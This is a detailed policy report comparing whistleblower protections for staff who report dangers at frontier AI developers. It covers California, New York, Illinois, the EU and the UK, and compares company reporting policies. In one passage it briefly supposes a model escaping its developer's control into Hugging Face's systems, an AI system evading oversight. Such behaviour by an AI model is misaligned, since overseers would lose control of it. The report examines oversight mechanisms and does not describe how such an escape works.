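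If a company retaliates, a covered employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The federal bill S. 1792 would divide the burden of proof the same way. A court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

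The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop a dismissal while the case continues. The employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. For a foreign researcher whose visa depends on the job, a quick order could be worth more than compensation two years later.

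Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay, other damages or a deadline for suing, and for letting companies force workers into private arbitration. These omissions may matter less than she suggests, because SB 53 adds to the remedies in other California laws. Luskin notes that workers can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. But a worker would need a lawyer to piece these remedies together.

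Government fines will not deter a large company from retaliating. The fine for retaliation comes from the general whistleblower law and is at most $10,000 per violation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* warns employers about civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 lists those penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a company's own safety framework, not for retaliation. It is also unclear who should enforce the new protections. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for legislators before their final vote, noted that the bill did not clearly name a responsible agency.

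### How the bill became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to regulate frontier developers in 2024 with SB 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, that bill would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a panel of experts for advice.

The panel published its report in June 2025. The Public Press says the report recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The panel seems to have been more tentative, since it also pointed out that covering contractors would cost developers more. In a passage that supporters of SB 53 quoted to the Senate, the panel noted that dangerous conduct may break no law, and that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities". SB 53 followed this suggestion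 for catastrophic risks but protects far fewer people than the panel discussed.

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators replaced dozens of lines and limited the protection for reporting dangers to covered employees. The Assembly passed the amended bill a week later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

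It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener told the Public Press he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic later supported the bill publicly.

Some of SB 53's own supporters objected to the new wording. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the protections had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, criticise the late removal of protections for outside evaluation organisations. They argue that evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they lack employees' conflicts of interest. A developer can now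 use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger the developer has chosen to ignore.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, SB 53's co-sponsor, defended the limits as a guard against misuse and leaks of trade secrets. He told the Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage insiders could do and did not want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private".

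Trade secrets are a weak reason for leaving out contractors. SB 53 protects no one who reports to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. State officials must also "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. If the law covered contractors, their reports to the Attorney General would have the same safeguards. Gandhi's other concern, misuse, is more plausible, since each additional protected person could sue after an ordinary dismissal. But Encode also supports S. 1792, which covers contractors, so it probably accepted the narrower text in California to get a law passed.

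In its letter of opposition, the tech industry's Chamber of Progress argued that even the definition of catastrophic risk was too broad, left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators" and could penalise responsible developers. Some of the letter concerned an earlier draft with a $100 million spending threshold that is not in the final law. The objection about interpretation still applies, since two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether a model might injure more than 50 people.

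### Does SB 53 protect warnings before harm?

SB 53 protects warnings made before harm occurs. A covered employee can report activities that "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. Any employee can also report a violation, such as a misleading safety statement, before it hurts anyone. The San Francisco Public Press was wrong to report that the law protects workers "only after the occurrence of harm" and to list warnings before harm as "Not protected" in a comparison with other laws.

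The mistake seems to come from the list of critical safety incidents, three of which require actual harm. The Public Press treated the list as the problems that employees may report, whereas the statute uses it to determine which employees SB 53 covers. The article accepts that an employee who predicts a catastrophe can qualify, but quotes Rosenberg's objection that this would take "a crystal ball" and demonstrable proof. SB 53 doesn't require proof, so a tester whose results gave good reason to expect mass casualties would be protected even if the results later turned out to be wrong.

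A narrower version of the criticism is correct. SB 53 does not protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law and might kill 30 people, or about a loss of control that might injure one. Sayidali and colleagues imagined an OpenAI employee who foresaw a model's escape into Hugging Face's systems. Escape from a developer's control is one of the three kinds of event that SB 53 covers, but the employee would also have needed reason to believe that the escape could seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Few people could have estimated that in advance.

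### New York's general law

Wiener called SB 53 "a very bold new step" because it protects reports of dangers that may be legal. New York's Labor Law Section 740 had protected such reports in every industry since January 2022. The law, which the New York State Department of Labor reproduces in full in its *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, protects a worker who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no minimum number of victims, and the Institute for Law & AI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person.

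Section 740 covers current and former employees, whether or not the problem falls within their job duties. It also covers independent contractors who are not employers. They can report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes courts, police, government agencies, state legislatures, and Congress and its members. As in California, the law does not protect reports to journalists.

New York's main disadvantage is that workers usually have to tell their employer first. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The law waives this requirement in several situations, including:

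- an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- a reasonable belief that the supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem;
- a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

A covered employee in California can go straight to the Attorney General.

Workers in New York have two years to sue and can have a jury trial. They can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. But the employer doesn't have to prove its innocent explanation by clear and convincing evidence, and a worker whose case has no basis may have to pay the employer's legal costs. Unlike California's law, New York's also doesn't prohibit contracts that prevent a report.

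### Four people who report the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to release a model next month. Its tests suggest that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and four people have good reason to believe that an attack could kill hundreds: a safety tester, an engineer who trains the models, a self-employed contractor and an outside board member. Nobody has been hurt, and the company has broken no law. After each of the four raises the danger inside the company, gets no response and writes to the state's Attorney General, the company removes them all.

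| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Yes, as a covered employee | Yes |
| Training engineer | Probably not, unless the job includes managing such risks | Yes |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Yes |
| Outside director | No | Probably not |

In California, if the company had publicly described the model as safe, the engineer could report that statement as misleading, which is a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 would then apply. Section 1102.5 covers only employees, so the contractor and the director would gain no protection from it.

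California may still protect some contractors. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time could argue in court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their suppliers' contracts too, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible for the same worker. A contractor would find out whether this argument worked only after losing the contract and going to court.

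In New York, a contract tester qualifies if self-employed but may not if employed by an evaluation company, because section 740 protects reports about the worker's own employer and the danger is at the developer. The outside director probably does not qualify, because directors supervise the company rather than work under its direction. An executive who also sits on the board could qualify as an employee.

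In California, SB 53 requires the company to show directors its employees' warnings every quarter. But a director who thought the company's response was inadequate and told the Attorney General would have less protection than the employee who wrote the warning.

The four people cannot choose which state's law applies to them. California's Labor Code applies to employees whose contracts are under California law, and New York's law would normally apply to people who work there. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so many workers whom New York's section 740 would help cannot use it.

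### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will not add whistleblower protections, though the original bill included them. That bill would have set penalties for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. It would have protected contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees.

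Sources differ on when New York removed the whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed it. But when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press had already reported that New York would rely on its existing law. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, none about whistleblowers.

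New York's RAISE Act gives developers duties much like California's, and section 740 still protects anyone who reports a breach of them. But workers in New York will not have a legal right to an anonymous internal channel or to monthly updates.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies most of California's whistleblower provisions almost word for word, including the definition of a covered employee and the threshold for catastrophic risk. Its main addition is to let covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency, which will receive developers' incident reports. An earlier Illinois bill would have protected officers, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, but SB 315 protects them only if they are employees.

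Illinois and California both require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois goes beyond California in requiring them. Illinois's law, SB 315, gives covered employees less in one respect, because it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees. It also states that it creates no private right to sue over violations, so an employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

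That general act is stronger than SB 315 for most purposes. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about something they believe in good faith is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". So the training engineer from the example would qualify in Illinois, and a danger to a few people could be enough.

SB 315 also adds a clause to the general act that forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. Unlike the act's other main clauses, it does not specify who must receive the report. An employee who told a newspaper that a developer had broken the AI law could therefore argue that the clause protects them. That protection would go further than any in California or New York, but a court might decide that the legislature meant to cover only reports to the usual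 recipients. The clause will have limited use at first, because large developers in Illinois do not need to publish and follow a safety framework until 2028.

SB 315 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it may cite the wrong section. The exemption refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A judge would probably correct the reference, but until a court or the legislature does so, employees cannot be certain that their reports will stay confidential.

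### The first year of SB 53

Only California's AI-specific protections applied in 2026, and there is little public evidence of how people used them. Reports to the Attorney General are confidential, and an employee who raises a concern internally may never tell anyone else. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, still described California in November as making its first choices about how to carry out the law.

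Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. Judging whether a technical warning is serious requires such expertise. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, had estimated that SB 53 would require eight new staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money.

The federal government may also try to overturn the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue states over their AI regulations, and Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override them. If either effort succeeded, SB 53's protections for covered employees would be at risk. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 are probably safer because they are general employment laws.

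The first official figures will come from California's Attorney General, who must publish anonymised information every year from 1 January 2027 about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The figures will leave out warnings that stayed inside a company or went only to a federal agency, and SB 53 does not require them to include reports by other employees under section 1102.5. A low number could therefore mean that employees had few concerns, were afraid to report them, or reported them elsewhere.

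## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom protect people who report AI risks?

The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 that has included breaches of its AI Act. The protection covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants, whom California's SB 53 leaves out, but the EU rules rarely help staff who work in the United States. The United Kingdom's older law covers fewer people but also protects those who warn about dangers that break no law.

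### Who can report under the EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum protections. Each of the 27 member states must write EU directives into its own law, and may offer more protection than this one requires. A worker who suffers retaliation therefore sues under national law, such as Ireland's or Germany's, and the details vary by country.

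The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including:

- current and former employees, trainees and volunteers;
- self-employed contractors, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers;
- shareholders and board members, including non-executive directors;
- job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment.

It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report, and any company that the reporter owns or works for. This could matter to independent evaluators, because if an evaluator's employee reported a developer to a regulator, the developer could not lawfully cancel the evaluator's contract in retaliation.

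The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the Directive covers, such as product safety or data protection. The breach need not have happened yet if it is "very likely to occur", and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts even if it is technically lawful. The reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but can face penalties for knowingly reporting false information.

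The Directive does not protect people who report a danger that breaches no EU rule, so it is narrower than New York's section 740 or the federal bill S. 1792. This gap is smaller for frontier AI than for most technologies, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A developer that ignored evidence that its model could help someone make a pathogen would probably be breaking that requirement.

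### Reporting inside the company, to an authority or in public

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the person who made it within three months what they have done or plan to do. Member states must encourage people to try this channel first if it is safe and likely to work, but people can go straight to a public authority. The authority has the same deadlines, except that it can take six months to report back in justified cases.

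The Directive also protects people who go public, which neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 does. A reporter qualifies if they have already told an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. They can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible;
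- reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

An employee who expected a dangerous release next month could not wait three months for the authority's answer and would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. A court might later disagree that the danger was imminent. In a guide for AI workers on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, Koivula and Koch warn that member states have written this part of the Directive into law differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

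### The reversed burden of proof

Under the Directive, a worker need only show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, a covered employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The Directive's rule helps workers because the employer usually holds the evidence of why it dismissed someone.

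Retaliation includes dismissal, a bad reference, blacklisting across an industry and financial loss. Member states must ensure full compensation, so a company that took back a critic's shares would probably have to pay for them.

Under the Directive, a reporter is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive this right or force the reporter into private arbitration. Member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to. A regulator could argue that a company does this merely by making departing staff sign an agreement like OpenAI's old one, even if nobody obeys it.

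The strength of these rights depends on the national laws that carry them out. All 27 countries now have such laws, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, was due to publish an evaluation by December 2025 and was still working on it in April 2026. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* suggests that the evaluation could lead to a revision of the Directive.

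### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". An employee who reports a breach of the AI Act no longer has to argue that it also breaches older rules on product safety or privacy.

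Article 87 took effect on the AI Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it changed neither Article 87 nor the general start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, in time to postpone those duties.

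The postponement still limits what people can report under Article 87, because ignoring the postponed duties will not breach the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties of general-purpose model developers, which matter most to staff at frontier developers, already apply.

Countries may also be late in updating their national laws. Germany's draft law on the AI Act included an amendment to its whistleblower act to implement Article 87. The final law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), was published on 28 July, five days before the deadline. A worker in a country that had not updated its law could cite Article 87, but might have to persuade a court that the article was enough on its own.

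Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive would protect a report about risks that come solely from a company's internal use of a model. The AI Act exempts models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model. The argument is weaker if staff also use the model for everyday work, or if the company plans to sell it in Europe. Outsiders know least about these internal models, and until a court decides, employees who report risks from them have the least certain protection.

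### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act against general-purpose model developers, opened a reporting channel on 24 November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to those developers, or to providers of the AI systems the office supervises. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, which requires their name and contact details.

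A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer the AI Office's questions without giving their name. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

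Only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI calls the framework promising but says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. It also advised the Commission on the tool's policies, so its praise is not fully independent. The Commission does not seem to have published how many people have used the tool.

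AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information through the tool about any activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they breach the AI Act. But an employee who used the tool to report a lawful danger could lose the Directive's protection, unless they had reasonable grounds to think it was a breach.

Before August 2026, people who reported even a clear breach of the AI Act could not count on protection from retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that employees had no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to make such a report, which left anonymity as their main safeguard.

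The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, also addresses retaliation. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to promote a healthy "risk culture". It lists signs of such a culture, including telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples, so a company could follow the code without adopting each one. Unlike the Directive, the example on retaliation covers information about risks even when there is no breach. A developer that follows it worldwide would also be promising not to retaliate against staff outside Europe.

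### A report from San Francisco

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that their employer, a US developer, is selling a model in Europe without the cybersecurity protections that the AI Act requires. The engineer could report this through the AI Office's tool, which AIWI confirms people outside the EU may use.

The office can act on the report because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model from Europe. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is already making inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI.

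The office's inspection powers are weaker outside the EU. The Digital Omnibus lets the office's officials enter business premises, copy records and question staff when they investigate AI systems under its supervision, but only at premises in the EU. They could inspect an American developer's sales office in Dublin but not its San Francisco headquarters, where its security team works. The office can still order the developer to preserve documents and answer questions, and fine it for each day that it refuses. A detailed tip about an American developer is therefore especially valuable, because it can help the office identify which documents to demand.

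If the company identifies and fires the engineer, European law will probably not help. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects people whose working relationship is under EU law, and AIWI says that a California employee would not receive the EU's protection from retaliation. If a colleague in Dublin were fired after sending the same report, the company would have to prove that the firing was not retaliation, and the colleague could claim full compensation.

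American law may not help the engineer either. SB 53 doesn't mention foreign regulators, and a purely European breach would not qualify under California's general whistleblower law. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to American officials but not to the AI Office, so the company could dismiss the engineer and also sue them for giving trade secrets to the AI Office.

The engineer would be safer if the same facts also pointed to a breach of American law. If the company had misled investors about its security, for example, the engineer could report that to the SEC. AIWI says that the engineer would not automatically lose the SEC's protection by writing to the AI Office, but would have to follow a separate procedure and should see a lawyer first.

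Otherwise the engineer depends on staying anonymous, which the investigation itself could make harder. If only six people knew about the security problem, the company might infer from the office's first request for documents that one of them had talked. Under the Digital Omnibus, companies facing proceedings over AI systems can see parts of the office's file. This access excludes confidential information, but the office may still disclose what it needs to prove a breach. An engineer who supplied the only copy of a decisive document would therefore be at serious risk of being identified.

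### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU in 2020 and did not adopt the Directive. The UK's own whistleblowing law matters for AI mainly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to employment law. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and relates to a type of wrongdoing listed in the Act. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to anyone's health or safety. A DeepMind tester could therefore qualify for protection by warning about a lawful release that was likely to endanger one person. A tester who feared an improbable catastrophe might struggle to meet the "likely" requirement, but could argue that even a small chance of mass death endangers people now.

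In other respects, UK law is weaker than the Directive. It covers "workers", which generally leaves out job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and people who run their own businesses. An employee who claims unfair dismissal wins only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. Most employers also have no general duty to set up a reporting channel or answer a report. Newry Chamber's *UK Whistleblowing Protections* (2025), an article from a business group in Northern Ireland, describes the Act as outdated and distrusted.

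In the UK, workers who report concerns outside their company have the safest legal protection if they go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list. Disclosures to journalists are protected only under stricter conditions. One of these conditions covers failures of an "exceptionally serious nature". The government guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* notes that the law does not define this phrase, so a tribunal or court must decide each case. A worker who told the press about a dangerous AI model would therefore find out only afterwards whether it qualified.

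The UK has no general AI regulator, so no regulator on the list seems responsible for the safety of frontier models. An employee could take a privacy problem to the Information Commissioner or a breach of online safety rules to Ofcom, the communications regulator. But a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon might fall outside both regulators' remits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the expertise to judge such a warning, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

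Established regulators show what a suitable recipient could do. The Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026) reports 271 disclosures in the year to March 2026, of which the Bank reasonably believed 257 were legally protected. Prescribed persons must publish such a report every year, so outsiders can at least see whether workers use the channel.

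Reform has been slow, and the government's Anti-Corruption Strategy 2025 committed only to "explore opportunities for reform". Research the government published in July 2025 collected proposals in *Appendices A to K*, including a wider definition of "worker", a duty on organisations to respond to concerns, and more sector-specific prescribed persons. Newry Chamber also mentions a Private Member's Bill for stronger, more centralised protection, but such bills seldom pass without government support. Parliament's one recent change to the list of wrongdoing was the addition of sexual harassment, in force since 6 April 2026, according to the government factsheet *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*.

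UK ministers could give AI workers an official body to report to without waiting for wider reform, because they can add to the list of such bodies, known as prescribed persons, by order. They recently added the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms, through an order that was laid before Parliament on 1 May 2026 and took effect on 2 June (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026). They could do the same for the AI Security Institute, although developers that now voluntarily let it test their models might become more guarded if it also received complaints from their staff.

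## Where can an employee take a concern, inside the company and outside it?

Most people who report a problem at work tell their employer first. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received SEC awards had tried to raise the matter internally, according to a 2021 SEC report that AIWI's *AI Companies* cites. The company's whistleblowing policy mainly determines what happens next, including who can report, who investigates and what the reporter will hear back. The law adds a few requirements, such as the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 mandates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of leading developers, found that only two of nine developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a policy by June 2026.

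### What happens to a report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest such policy that any frontier developer has published. A safety tester at OpenAI might believe that next month's model could help someone make a pathogen and that its safeguards are too weak. The policy encourages the tester to raise this first in ordinary work discussions, because judging such a concern requires a lot of context. If those discussions don't resolve the concern, or the tester feels uncomfortable speaking openly, the tester can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance manages the line and can ask questions through it without learning who the tester is.

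The next step depends on whether OpenAI treats the report as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern". Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The investigator interviews people, gathers documents, and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The employee who made the report should get an update within 30 days. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

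The tester's warning would probably count as an AI Safety Concern, which gets a review instead of an investigation. Compliance and subject experts check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. They may conclude that those people have already made the decision, or they may pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct process. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised it when the review has finished, which could be after the model's release.

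The warning could therefore stall in several places. The tester's own team might dismiss it, or Compliance might consider the matter settled. Even if the warning reached the Safety Advisory Group and the group agreed with it, OpenAI's leadership could override the group, according to the Future of Life Institute. The policy gives the tester no right to appeal to the board at any stage.

A tester who suspected that someone had broken a rule on purpose might get a stronger response. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional breach also fits the definition of misconduct, so it should lead to an investigation with deadlines.

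OpenAI's policy also covers contractors, though they should usually go to their own employer first if the problem does not involve OpenAI's employees. Everyone may report to an outside authority, such as Congress or California's Attorney General, without telling OpenAI. The policy does not list independent evaluators among these authorities, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. If the tester took the results to METR without permission, Compliance could investigate the tester.

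AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had met, at least in part, eight of the 13 recommendations that AIWI made about the previous version of the policy. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives. It also found no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may send them anyway.

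AIWI's more basic objection is that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, and their contracts usually say so. If OpenAI dismissed a tester who had reported a concern, the tester would therefore need to rely on a statute, and there might not be one that applies.

### What the other developers offer

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other kinds of misconduct are covered by policies that Anthropic has not published. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Reports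 about that officer go to the company's president.

This arrangement sends a warning to someone who can act on it quickly. But that person also helps run the safety policy that the company may have broken, so they may be judging their own work. One strength is that the policy also seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations report, whereas SB 53 leaves them out.

Anthropic's policy covers only breaches, so employees can report fewer concerns under it when the company weakens its commitments. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic for replacing its commitment to pause development unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause may now have no breach to report.

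Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their whistleblowing policies. Google's public code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce, which includes contractors. Google gave the institute more detail in a survey. Judging by the institute's scores, Google appears to offer some form of appeal and to protect certain disclosures to the media. These terms would be unusually strong, but outsiders cannot check the survey answers against the policy.

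Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is not public. The company told the institute that it was also writing a procedure for reports of catastrophic danger and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

xAI has said that its employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. It described a ban on retaliation in a survey in 2025 but did not answer the 2026 survey.

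| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Only for breaches of its safety policy | No | No | No |
| AI concerns covered | Any risk of harm from its models | Breaches of its safety policy | Breaches of safety commitments and poor risk management | Similar to Google; new procedure in preparation | Imminent threats to public safety |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | No two-way system shown | Existing hotline; AI procedure in preparation | No two-way system shown |
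| Contractors | Yes | Yes, though the exact scope is unclear | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Appeal to the board or an independent body | No | No | Partial, by its own account | No | No |
| Regular case numbers | No | No | No | No | No |

Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not published a policy either, though Mistral says it has one.

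Without case numbers, it is hard to tell whether any of these channels works. According to AIWI, Anthropic once informally gave METR some information about how much staff used its channel, and has promised to monitor the system. Companies in other industries disclose more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

### The campaign for published policies

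AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies on 30 July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. Five of the six companies it targeted had not published one, according to the launch post, *Call on AI companies*. The sixth, OpenAI, had released a three-page policy in October 2024 after the dispute over its exit agreements. More than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics, joined the campaign.

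AIWI asks for two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its policy, including who may report, who investigates, how long the process takes and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how many reporters later left the company. AIWI treats Level 1 as only the minimum because a company can ignore even an excellent policy.

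Companies have little reason to keep their whistleblowing policies secret. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That argument does not apply to a document that only names the department that reads complaints.

Publishing the policy would also let staff read it without anyone at work noticing. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took whistleblowing training. OpenAI employees can now read their company's policy at home, but xAI employees may have to ask for theirs.

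The companies reacted differently. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, and OpenAI expanded its own to 13 pages in January 2026.

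It is unclear how much of this the campaign caused. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI sent its findings. AIWI says Anthropic acted without pressure from regulators, but SB 53 took effect two weeks after AIWI announced the publication. SB 53 would probably have required both companies to revise their procedures anyway, though it did not require them to publish the revised versions.

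### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI has also interviewed and surveyed current and former workers at frontier AI companies, including contractors. A large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A ban on retaliation offers little protection against consequences such as being left out of meetings, because it would be hard to prove that the report was the reason.

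Ganz and Koch report that every insider surveyed was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, but they do not say how many people answered. People who respond to a whistleblower support group may also be more worried than their colleagues, so the survey is better evidence of what deters some insiders than of how common those fears are.

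### The scores in the AI Safety Index

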